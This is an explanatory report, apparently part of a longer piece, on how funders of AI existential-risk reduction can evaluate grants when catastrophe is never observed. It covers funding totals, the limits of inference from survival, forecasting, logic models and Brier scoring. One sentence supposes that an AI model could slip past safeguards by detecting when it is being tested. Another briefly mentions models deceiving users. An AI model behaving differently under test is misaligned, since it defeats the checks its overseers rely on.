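# Learning which interventions work when existential catastrophe is never observed

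## Why funders of AI risk reduction never see the outcome

A small group of foundations and wealthy donors pays for AI safety, which is work to lower the chance that artificial intelligence causes human extinction. These funders most want to prevent an existential catastrophe, meaning the death of everyone or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. No such catastrophe has happened, and a funder who made a grant in 2016 can't check ten years later whether it lowered the risk. If everyone died, nobody would be left to check.

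Charities that hand out bednets against malaria are far better placed to learn whether their work succeeds. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) describes one bednet grant from Coefficient Giving, an American funder that is also the largest in AI safety (it was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025). The grant gives the charity Malaria Consortium $62.6 million to distribute more than 16 million nets in four Nigerian states, protecting over 27 million people. No one can identify a particular child who would have died without a net, but researchers have run randomised trials comparing child deaths in African villages that were given nets and villages that were not. To estimate the deaths a new campaign averts, an analyst multiplies the number of children who will sleep under the nets by the death rate among such children and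 by the fraction by which nets cut deaths in the trials. Each factor has some error (nets tear, mosquitoes evolve resistance), but more data reduces it, and a funder who is badly wrong has a decent chance of finding out.

Unlike funders of bednets, funders of AI risk reduction have no outcome feedback, which means they cannot see whether the result a programme was supposed to change did change.

### Four obstacles

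Four things stand in the way, and they are worth keeping apart, because a remedy for one can leave the others untouched.

The event has not occurred. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, point out that catastrophes of this kind offer few or no past cases from which to learn what prevents them. A count of zero extinctions fits a world where the grants worked. It fits equally well a world where the risk was never high, or one where everybody has so far been lucky. (How much anyone can infer from a record of survival is a statistical problem in its own right.)

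An existential catastrophe could also occur only once. Most other rare events eventually produce data. Airlines can go years without a crash, for example, but when a plane does crash, investigators examine the wreckage and engineers fix the next design. Extinction would leave no one to study what went wrong.

Funders also never see the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the grant. A bednet funder doesn't see it either, but can compare a village that got nets with a similar one nearby that didn't. An AI funder has no second Earth to compare with. One of the field's long-running disputes is about a counterfactual of this kind. Coefficient Giving, under its old name, granted $30 million to OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT. As Campos and Schiff recount, critics hold that the money helped OpenAI succeed, which sped up AI progress and increased the risk. Defenders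 reply that without the grant OpenAI would not have failed but would have raised money a little earlier or from somebody else, and that the grant may have bought some say over how seriously the company took safety. The two sides can agree on every observable fact, including that OpenAI got the money and prospered, and still disagree about whether the grant did good or harm, because that depends on what would have happened without it.

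That last doubt, about whether reaching a goal would lower the risk or raise it, is called sign uncertainty. Lightcone Infrastructure, an organisation at the centre of the field, shut down one of its core programmes because its leaders were seriously unsure whether the programme's effect had been positive or negative.

Finally, many actors work on the same risk at once. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, secured over $30 million in commitments during 2025, with Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the main supporters (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). If its research turns out to matter, it's hard to say which funder's money was responsible. It's also hard to divide credit between grantees. Campos and Schiff imagine a researcher, Alice, whose question ten other teams are also pursuing. Her grant may have made very little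 difference, since one of the other teams might well have found the answer anyway. AI companies and governments are working on the same risk too, so even if the danger visibly fell, no funder could tell how much it had contributed.

Ordinary charities also face the last two of these difficulties, the missing counterfactual and the many actors involved, and evaluators have tools for both. But most of those tools need an observable outcome. Campos and Schiff contrast AI risk reduction with the environmental movement, whose funders may disagree about who deserves credit for a cleaner river but can at least measure the water quality.

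### From activity to impact

Evaluators, whose trade is finding out whether programmes work, sort what a grant brings about into four levels. Take an invented but ordinary case. A funder gives a think tank $500,000 to spend two years working for a law that would make AI companies submit their strongest models to outside safety tests before release. (The size is realistic: in *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a 2026 call for policy proposals, the Astralis Foundation offered around $10 million in all, with most grants between $100,000 and $2 million.)

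| Level | What it means | In the example | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | What the grantee does | Staff study testing methods and meet legislators | The grantee, and the funder if it asks |
| Output | What the grantee produces | A report, a draft bill, a series of briefings | Anyone who reads them |
| Outcome | What other people do differently | The legislature passes the law; a company holds back a model that failed its test | Anyone can see the law, but the grant's part in it is hard to establish |
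| Impact | The change in what the funder ultimately cares about, compared with no grant | A lower probability of extinction | Nobody |

In "outcome feedback", "outcome" means the final result, at the level of impact in the table. A law is better described as a milestone, an intermediate result that should lead to lower risk. A funder who counts laws, papers or trained researchers because the risk itself can't be observed is using a proxy, something measurable in place of the thing that matters. Campos and Schiff note that the choice of proxy already depends on a view about which paths lead to disaster. Two funders with different views can therefore disagree about whether the same law is progress.

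In *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum (for people who try to do the most good per dollar), a commenter roughly estimated the impact of a campaign for a law regulating the training of the most advanced AI models. The commenter gave the law a 4% chance of passing and assumed that, if passed, it would cut the probability of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point. The expected reduction is 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004, or 400 "microdooms", where a microdoom is a one-in-a-million reduction in that probability. The commenter used a similar method to estimate that a year of research by an average participant in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, achieves 1.6 microdooms, so the campaign would reduce the risk by the same amount as 250 such years.

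The commenter called both estimates terrible, though better than nothing, and added that a badly drafted law could hand control to the industry and raise the risk by five points instead. A reply in the thread objected that uncertainty this wide makes a final number misleading for donors who don't know the field well. Later events probably won't settle the matter, because if the law passes and humanity survives, that will not be evidence for or against the one-point guess.

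A second Earth wouldn't be much help either. Suppose an experimenter had as many copies of the planet as she liked, made the grant on half of them and counted the survivors. Take the risk without the grant to be 10%, purely for illustration, so that 400 microdooms bring it down to 9.96%. The usual approximation for the size of each group in a trial is

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the baseline risk and d the difference to detect, and the constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the conventional 5% significance level. With p = 0.10 and d = 0.0004, n comes to about 8.8 million Earths in each group. A grant can be well worth making and still have an effect far too small for any realistic experiment to pick up.

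### Monitoring and evaluation

Monitoring a grant means checking whether the grantee did what it promised, and evaluating it means finding out whether the work mattered. AI funders can monitor about as well as anyone, but they run into the obstacles above when they try to evaluate.

Bednets again show the difference. The Against Malaria Foundation's notice *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) displays running totals of about 474 million nets funded and 853 million people protected. These monitoring figures don't measure deaths, so the evidence linking nets to deaths comes from the trials.

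Funders of AI work still can't link their grants to a lower risk of catastrophe. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger lists the organisation's biggest successes over a decade. He writes that its global health grants have saved over 100,000 lives, and that its AI grants "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" and supported people who went on to define it. His best example is MATS, which had five fellows in its first cohort and now takes around 100 at a time. MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. That figure is impressive for a programme that began with a $250,000 grant in 2019, but it doesn't show how many of those people would have entered the field anyway, or whether their work makes a catastrophe less likely.

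### Who spends the money, and on what

Coefficient Giving, which draws mainly on the fortune of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, is by far the largest funder of AI risk reduction. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a post from September 2026, it reported committing $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and said it expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

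Coefficient Giving's AI fund has made more than 570 grants. *Navigating Transformative AI* lists their purposes as technical research, governance and policy, "capacity building" (more trained people and more organisations), and projects that would matter most if very powerful AI arrives soon. The largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, supports Resolution, a new organisation for research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Redwood Research, a technical lab, is to get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, $68 million over three.

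Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of thirteen funders, gives a wider picture. These are the eight that expect to give the most in 2026, leaving out one fund whose figures are mostly guesswork:

| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Expected 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Foundation, mainly Tuna and Moskovitz money | $409M | $1B |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
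| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to major donors | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund with over a dozen donors | no figure | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant rounds, long financed by Jaan Tallinn | $35M | $64M |
| Lightcone Commons | Pooled grant rounds, new in 2026 | $0 | $45M |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M |

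The thirteen rows total roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, but both totals are uncertain. Manifund lists $409 million for Coefficient Giving in 2025, while the organisation's own figure is $351 million, because Manifund adds together two public grant lists, one of which covers catastrophic risks more broadly. Longview's $200 million was a target in hiring materials that it has since taken down, and Macroscopic's $100 million includes causes other than AI. The totals also count some money twice, when one funder gives to another that passes it on.

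The funders are less independent of one another than they appear. Moskovitz, who funds Coefficient Giving, also supplied about $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main round of 2026. Outsiders also can't always see where the money goes. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving's public database omits the $160 million grant to Resolution, and as of November 2026 the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its grants for what it calls AI resilience.

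Much of this spending depends on the judgement of a few people. A recruiting post for Coefficient Giving, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, says a new hire would likely direct more than $30 million in the first year. A typical grant there now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety. There are good reasons to hurry if powerful AI is close, but a grantmaker who is consistently wrong about what lowers the risk could direct money at this scale for an entire career without any outcome revealing the error.

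More money may be coming. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that the seven co-founders of the AI company Anthropic say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the price of its November 2026 IPO. No one knows how much of that would go to AI safety. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, notes that the company's filing describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable.

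People who have thought about how to spend such sums without outcome feedback hold five broad views:

- Little can be learned, because without outcomes nobody can tell a grant that lowered the risk from one that did nothing.
- Earlier steps can be measured, so a funder should write down how a grant is supposed to lead to lower risk (its theory of change) and check the steps that come into view.
- Forecasts can replace outcomes, with skilled forecasters estimating how much a given policy would change the probability of catastrophe.
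- Smaller failures supply the missing feedback, since accidents and near misses expose weak safeguards before a catastrophe does.
- Funders should spread their bets across approaches and judge the people they fund, because the results will stay hidden.

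## The view that little can be learned

Sceptics argue that humanity's survival so far is almost no evidence about whether any grant in this field worked, and a short calculation supports their claim.

### What a run of safe years shows

Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year without some programme and 0.5% a year if the programme works. (This is generous, since a programme that halved the entire risk would be one of the best uses of money in history.) A year then passes safely. The chance of that was 0.995 if the programme works and 0.99 if it does nothing. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, a funder should multiply her odds that the programme works by the ratio of those two numbers, about 1.005. If each year's risk is independent of the others, ten safe years give

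(0.995 / 0.99)¹⁰ ≈ 1.05

so a funder who began at even odds should end the decade 51% confident that the programme works. To reach odds of 20 to 1 she would need

n = ln 20 / ln(0.995 / 0.99) ≈ 2.996 / 0.00504 ≈ 595 years.

Humanity probably wouldn't last 595 years. Even with the programme working, an annual risk of 0.5% would leave only about a 5% chance of surviving that long.

Real grants reduce the risk by far less than half. Suppose the campaign for a law on AI training would cut the risk from 10% to 9.96% if it worked. If humanity then survives the whole dangerous period, the odds that the campaign worked rise by a factor of 0.9004 / 0.9, or about 1.0004.

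A safe record is more useful for putting a ceiling on the risk. If the annual risk is p, the chance of n safe years is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians often reject any value of p that would have made the record less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05, and using the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

which statisticians call the rule of three. Ten safe years therefore rule out only an annual risk above roughly 30% (26% without the approximation). Showing that the risk is below 1% a year takes about 300 years.

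The same reasoning becomes powerful over very long periods. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, applied it to the 200,000 years or more that *Homo sapiens* has existed. They concluded that the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year, and probably below 1 in 87,000. They also warn that there is no similar guarantee for dangers our ancestors never faced. AI is one of these dangers, and its record is only a few years long. The risk also changes over time, so safe years with the weak systems of 2016 are little evidence that the much stronger systems of 2026 are safe.

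### Why engineers can't certify a system by running it

Engineers met this problem in software for aircraft and nuclear plants, where a failure can kill many people and so must be extremely rare. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to confirm that a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so a tester would wait about 1.14 million years for a failure when running one copy, or 114 years when running 10,000 copies at once. Even then, a single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

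Tracking how fast a program improves as engineers fix it may not let them avoid the wait. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first bug fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would be good enough after 23 fixes, but the last bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

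They found an exception for systems that can be tested much faster than they are used. A system that handles one input a day, but can be tested in a tenth of a second per input, would need only about 1.3 years of testing. Some AI failures can be studied this way, because a laboratory can run a model through many simulated tasks in a day and count how often it misbehaves, but nobody can run repeated trials of a grant's effect on the fate of humanity.

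Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini also concluded in 1993 that testing can't confirm very high reliability in software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites their work and notes that the difficulty is also recognised in IEC 61508, an international safety standard. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood describes the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically as "relatively modest".

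A record without failures is only modest evidence of future safety. If an observer begins by treating all failure rates as equally plausible and then watches a system run for t years without failing, her probability that it will run for another s years is t / (t + s). After ten safe years, she should give only even odds on ten more. Most people know more about AI than this observer knows about her system, and may have good reasons to be more or less worried. Their estimates then depend almost entirely on those reasons and very little on the safe record.

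### The anthropic shadow

This report has so far treated a safe record as weak evidence of low risk. Some philosophers have argued that, for events that kill everyone, a safe record isn't evidence at all, because nobody could have survived to observe any other record.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, made the argument with a model that is easiest to picture with many planets. Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth, each with a 50% chance of a supervolcanic eruption and a 10% chance that its inhabitants survive one. About 500 planets have an eruption, and on 50 of those somebody is left to write history. Together with the 500 quiet planets, that makes 550 planets with historians, of whom one in eleven finds an eruption in the past. A historian who took one in eleven as the chance of an eruption would be too low by a factor of 5.5. In general, if P is the chance of the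 event and Q the chance of surviving it, the factor is

(1 − P + PQ) / Q

which grows without limit as Q approaches zero. If eruptions always killed everyone, no historian on any planet would ever find one, however common they were. Ćirković and colleagues therefore say that the historical record deserves no confidence as a guide to events that would certainly end humanity. They were writing mainly about natural disasters, but the argument would apply equally to an AI that left no survivors.

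Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that survival is ordinary evidence. He imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives safely on Mars and knows Earth's whole history. Jill could have found that life on Earth had ended, so when she finds that it has lasted for a great many generations, she should conclude that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack knows everything about Earth that Jill knows. He also knows that he is Jack, but this has no bearing on volcanoes, so he should reach the same conclusion.

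On this account, the factor of 5.5 applies only to someone who already knows that the chance of an eruption is 50%, and who should therefore expect surviving historians to find eruptions less often than that. Real historians don't know the chance, and their long survival is a reason to think that eruptions are rare. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel, so the observed frequency is a good estimate of the chance over a long enough record. He acknowledges that his argument relies on a contested view of how people should reason about which person they are. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also opposes correcting for the effect, though it is labelled "extremely uncertain".

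Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accounted for the anthropic shadow and found that it had a limited effect on their estimate of natural extinction risk. If species like ours usually died out quickly, most of the few that survived to do science would have reached that point unusually early. Our species has a long history, which is evidence against such a high extinction rate. In their simplest model, correcting for the shadow raises the upper bound on natural risk by less than a factor of two. They find a large correction only if intelligent observers need a long and nearly fixed time to develop, which they consider implausible.

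For someone funding AI safety, the dispute over the anthropic shadow makes almost no practical difference. If Thomas is right, ten safe years favour the programme by 1.05 to 1. If Ćirković and colleagues are right, those years are no evidence either way. The case that little can be learned is strong even without the anthropic shadow, because the AI record is so short.

### Probabilities without a basis

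Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that estimates of existential risk from AI are little better than guesses, and that governments shouldn't base policy on them. A funder who can't learn from the record might hope to reason from such estimates instead. Narayanan and Kapoor consider each of the ways a forecaster might justify an estimate to a skeptic.

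A car insurer can estimate a driver's risk from past accidents among similar drivers, a set of cases that forecasters call a reference class. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes for extinction from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor object that we can't learn from any of these whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

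Forecasters can sometimes work from theory instead, as with asteroids. Nobody has recorded an impact that ended a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from the relation between the size of asteroids and how often they arrive. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate what size of impact would throw up enough dust to destroy global agriculture. The risk from AI depends on technical progress and on how governments and companies behave, and forecasters have no comparable theory of either.

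That leaves personal judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave answers too close to zero to read off the chart. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

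Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that track records can show which forecasters to trust. Suppose forecaster F always gives the true probability of an event. Forecaster G does the same, except that G never goes below 1%, and so rates a one-in-a-million event 10,000 times too high. If the true probabilities of the events are spread evenly between 0 and 1, F and G differ on only one forecast in a hundred, and the difference barely affects their scores. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that showing F is better would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and a trillion under the Brier score, two common methods of grading forecasts.

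Those figures overstate the problem, because an examiner could set aside the overall score and count how many of the events that G rated at exactly 1% actually happened. In this example about 0.5% of them would, and around 2,000 such forecasts (out of some 200,000 in all) would usually be enough to expose the error. But nobody has 2,000 settled questions about events that resemble human extinction, and skill at predicting elections may not carry over to such events.

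Narayanan and Kapoor limit their conclusion to public policy. They think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people can accept, and they accept that forecasts may be useful to private decision makers. Their argument about legitimacy therefore doesn't apply to a foundation giving away its own money, at least until it pays for a campaign to change the law. Their argument about evidence still applies, because a forecast with no basis is no better grounded when a foundation uses it.

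They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they expect to increase existential risk. One reader commented under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, it's hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would raise it. That seems right, and it is a problem for any sceptic who recommends a policy. Another commenter raised a problem that matters even more to funders, who need to know how much an intervention changes the risk. Climate scientists can describe a world without efforts to cut emissions, but it is much harder to describe AI development without safety work, because companies already try to make their products controllable to sell them.

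### Karnofsky's objections to the Singularity Institute

The lack of feedback was already an argument against particular grants when AI safety was a tiny field. The Singularity Institute was a small nonprofit that wanted to work out how to give a superhuman AI goals that were safe for humans. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, a charity evaluator he then helped run, would not recommend it. Many of his objections were about the nature of AI, but two were about feedback.

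The institute's plan needed a theory to be right the first time. Karnofsky imagined that the institute had built the AI, written a formal argument for its safety, and asked 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people to check the argument. He still put the chance of disaster above 90% if the institute then switched the AI on, because "complex plans usually fail when unaccompanied by feedback loops". He quoted a comparison with cryptography, where researchers still get security proofs wrong after decades of practice.

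His other complaint was that the institute had passed up chances to create useful feedback. He thought a lack of such feedback holds back nonprofits generally, so he liked groups that went out of their way to create it. The institute's few clear goals were basic ones, such as designing a new website. He suggested it seek endorsements from more impressive outsiders, or develop harmless innovations that other people would recognise as valuable, preferably by paying for them. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not yet answered clearly in writing.

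These tests would have measured competence, which is only part of what a funder needs to know. A group could sell a successful product and still be wrong about how to make a superhuman AI safe. GiveWell (2011) had published a conversation between Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, then a supporter of the institute and later the main backer of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Tallinn conceded that the value of safety tools is hard to assess because of the "unknown gap between now and where this work might be needed". Karnofsky answered that this was exactly his issue.

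He also rejected the common reply that, with stakes so high, even a tiny chance of success justifies a donation. He considered this a form of "Pascal's mugging", in which a big enough promised payoff can justify paying for anything, however unlikely the payoff is. He still called reducing existential risk fairly promising, and planned to investigate it through a project called GiveWell Labs, which later became Coefficient Giving. He suggested that donors set on the cause put money aside for better organisations in the future.

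### What a sceptical funder should do

Some people who accept all of this evidence would still give the money to bednets, or to another cause where results can be seen. Not knowing how much a grant lowers the risk doesn't justify that choice by itself, because the grant might lower it a lot. The case is stronger if unchecked estimates tend to be too high. Karnofsky gave a reason to expect this: when people judge a new project's chances, the organisations that come to mind are mostly the ones that succeeded.

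A donor who still cares most about extinction could fund only AI work with quick feedback, such as experiments on whether a training method stops models from deceiving their users. She would learn a good deal about the method, but she would turn away projects whose results take years and might spend much of her money on problems that AI companies would have solved anyway for commercial reasons.

A funder can also act without claiming to know which interventions work. She can make grants that seem reasonable and describe them as bets, without publishing a figure for how much risk they remove. This is honest, but it doesn't help her choose between two bets, decide whether untried approaches deserve money, or notice that a grant is making things worse.

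The main reply to the sceptics is that a funder can test the steps by which a grant is supposed to lower the risk, even if she can't observe the final result. For the think tank's grant to work, the legislature has to pass the law on outside safety tests, companies have to submit their models, the tests have to catch dangerous ones, and companies have to hold those back. Researchers can check some of these steps well before any catastrophe, for instance by training a model to misbehave in a known way and seeing whether the testers notice. If the testers don't notice, the funder has learned that this way of lowering the risk doesn't work. If they do, it has passed one check, but she still has to judge how much a working law would lower the risk of extinction.

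Bednet estimates also rely on a chain of steps, but the asteroid estimate, which Narayanan and Kapoor accept, is a closer parallel. Nobody has recorded an asteroid catastrophe of this kind, but scientists estimate its probability by measuring small impacts and nuclear explosions and using physics to link those measurements to the larger event. So the absence of past catastrophes isn't enough to rule out learning. AI researchers lack an equally trustworthy way to get from the steps they can measure to the catastrophe itself.

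Butler and Finelli examined a case where that connection fails. Engineers can build a very reliable machine from less reliable parts. If three computers each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a flight, and any one of them can fly the plane, multiplying gives a one-in-a-billion chance of losing all three. Each one-in-a-thousand figure is easy to test, but the multiplication is valid only if the computers fail independently. No feasible experiment can confirm independence at such low failure rates. Butler and Finelli found the assumption especially doubtful for software, even when separate teams write each version. Three safeguards on an AI model could likewise pass their separate tests and then fail together, for example because the model can detect when it is being tested.

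## The view that earlier steps can be measured

Funders who don't accept the sceptics' conclusion usually start from a logic model, a table or diagram of the steps by which a programme is supposed to work. The W.K. Kellogg Foundation's *Logic Model Development Guide* (2004) divides the model into resources, activities, outputs, outcomes and impact, and connects them with "if... then" statements. For example, if the staff have money, they can do the research, and if they do the research, they can draft a bill, and so on to the final goal.

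The guide illustrates this with a family flying from South Carolina to visit relatives in Des Moines. When they land in Charlotte and change planes for Cincinnati, they know they are on course. They can be confident because other people have flown to Des Moines before. There is no such precedent for an AI law reducing the risk of extinction, so a funder can check that a law has passed without being sure that it will reduce the risk.

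### A worked example

Take the think tank that wants a law on outside safety tests for AI models. Before paying, the funder and the think tank write down each step, the evidence that will count, a deadline, and the probability of the step if the earlier ones have happened. (All the numbers here are invented.)

| Step | Indicator | Due | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A legislator introduces the bill | The official text contains the testing clause | End of 2027 | 0.5 |
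| The legislature passes it | The clause survives in the final law | End of 2028 | 0.3 |
| A regulator enforces it | The regulator makes a company submit a model | End of 2030 | 0.6 |
| The law lowers the risk | None | None | A 5% risk falls by a hundredth of itself |

The chance that the first three steps all happen is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.09. A hundredth of 5% is 0.0005, or 500 microdooms, so the expected reduction in risk is 0.09 × 500 = 45 microdooms.

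Suppose a legislator introduces the bill on time. The chance of completing the chain doubles to 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and the expected reduction doubles to 90 microdooms. But the funder has learned nothing about the figure of 500, which was a guess at the start and is still a guess. If the law would in fact raise the risk by 500 microdooms, the expected harm has doubled too, and the funder has recorded a success. (Whether milestones track the risk is a separate question with its own evidence.)

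The funder also needs to revise its estimates for the later steps as news comes in. If the bill's sponsor dropped the penalties to win support, the funder might cut the chance of enforcement from 0.6 to 0.3. The probability of the whole chain would then be 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, the same as at the start, even though the think tank met its first target.

These figures don't yet account for what would have happened without the grant. If there was a 0.4 probability that a legislator would have introduced a similar bill anyway, the chain would have had a 0.072 chance of completion without the grant. The grant then adds 0.018, which is worth 9 microdooms rather than 45. The indicator can show that the bill exists, but not whether the 0.4 estimate was right, and working out who deserves credit for a law takes other methods.

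The funder learns more when a step is missed. If nobody has introduced the bill by the end of 2027, she knows that this plan has so far failed, whatever effect a testing law would have had on the risk. That is far better evidence than ten years of human survival would give her.

The *Magenta Book*, the UK government's guidance on evaluating public programmes, advises planning an evaluation while designing the programme, because evaluators may need baseline data or a comparison group before the programme starts. Committing to indicators early also stops a grantee from listing many possible achievements and later reporting only those that happened.

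### Grading the probabilities

A funder can grade a grantee's forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose the think tank estimated a 90% chance that it would publish its report on time, a 50% chance that a legislator would introduce the bill, a 60% chance that the bill would get a co-sponsor from the opposing party and a 20% chance that it would get a committee hearing. The first two happened and the last two didn't. The penalties are 0.01, 0.25, 0.36 and 0.04, for an average of 0.165.

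The score rewards honesty. If an event's true probability is p and the grantee states q, the expected penalty is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

which is smallest when q = p. A grantee who believes the chance is 30% but tells the funder 70% raises its expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.37. It may still exaggerate if the money depends on the promise and nobody looks at the score afterwards. The first term in the formula also shows how to get a good score without achieving much, since p(1 − p) is tiny for events that are nearly certain. A think tank that promises only to publish newsletters will look like an excellent forecaster.

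A funder can't learn much about one grantee from a few milestones. If a group gives ten targets a 70% chance each and hits only five, it might be overconfident, but an accurate forecaster would hit five or fewer about 15% of the time if the targets were independent. With a hundred such targets, an accurate forecaster would very rarely hit fifty or fewer. Scoring is therefore more useful for assessing a funder's whole portfolio than for deciding whether to renew a single grant.

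Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reported that Coefficient Giving's staff had logged 2,850 predictions about grants, of which 743 had come due and been scored as true or false. The average Brier score was 0.217. The staff were mostly well calibrated, so events they called 30% likely happened about 30% of the time. The exception was events they called more than 90% likely, which happened only slightly more than half the time, though there were just eight of these.

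They were weak at telling likely events from unlikely ones, a skill known as resolution. When about half of all events happen, perfect resolution lowers the score by 0.25, and theirs lowered it by 0.037. Prieto notes that staff made most forecasts in seconds or minutes and usually scored their own. Some predictions were about the funder's opinions, such as an 80% chance that it would want to renew the grant. A correct forecast of that kind shows that the funder can predict its own opinions, but it doesn't show that the grant worked.

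GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) describes a similar exercise with 198 resolved forecasts. GiveWell's researchers were slightly too optimistic about events they considered likely, and they and their grantees often underestimated how long things would take. In one forecast, the researchers gave a 60% chance that a water-treatment programme would reach a certain level of cost-effectiveness by April 2023. They couldn't score it when the date arrived because they didn't yet have enough new data to update the analysis.

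GiveWell has since compared some past grants with what it had expected of them. *Looking Back to Give Better* (GiveWell, 2026) reports that a programme run by New Incentives in Nigeria turned out about twice as cost-effective as forecast. It attributes the difference to economies of scale, savings by the charity, and a fall in the Nigerian currency that made dollars buy more. All three concern costs, which an AI funder could check just as easily. Measuring the early steps can therefore change an estimate by a factor of two, even if the last step remains a guess.

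### Agreeing on indicators for AI governance

Jack Lewars, whose firm Ultra Philanthropy advises major donors, argued in August 2026 that AI governance needs better monitoring more than almost any other kind of project. He wants funders and grantees to agree in writing on a few indicators before any money is paid. The grantee would give each one a probability, and both sides would score them once a year, including the failures. His firm sells this sort of help, but donors do seem to lack information about results. Future Matters, a think tank in Berlin, found that 13 of 22 major donors, including four of the six who worked at leading AI companies, couldn't tell whether AI governance work achieves anything.

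Lewars gives the example of a grantee that celebrated 20 policy recommendations in its report. When pressed, the grantee said that governments had fully or partly implemented only 20% of them. That might be a good result for policy work, but the donor would not have learned it from the report.

He also prints a plan that his firm agreed with a climate advocacy group in 2025:

| Goal | Stated chance |
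|---|---|
| Protect the subsidy for a Department of Energy loan office, and other department funding | 25% |
| Keep tax credits for advanced geothermal and nuclear power through at least 2029 | 60% |
| Pass the PROVE IT Act, on emissions intensity, in the 119th Congress | House 20%, Senate 30% |
| Pass a reworked carbon border charge in the 120th Congress | House 20%, Senate 25% |
| Pass an energy act with meaningful regulatory reform | 2027: House 15%, Senate 30%; 2029: House 20%, Senate 30% |
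| Pass a bipartisan permitting bill in the 119th Congress | 65% |
| If that fails, lay the groundwork for passing one in the next Congress | 75%, if Democrats control the House |

This is much more informative than a promise to hold 50 meetings with lawmakers. Low estimates also protect the group, because a donor who agreed to a 20% chance can't reasonably treat one failure as a broken promise. Lewars thinks the probabilities make it easier to spot both fundraisers who promise too much and grantees who set themselves easy targets. When a group is 95% sure of reaching every goal, he looks harder at whether the goals matter.

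The plan doesn't estimate the chance that a bill will pass both chambers, as it must to become law. For the PROVE IT Act, that chance could be as high as 20% if the House would pass the bill only if the Senate did too, or 6% if the two votes were independent. "Groundwork" is also vague enough that the group and its donor could disagree about whether it had been laid.

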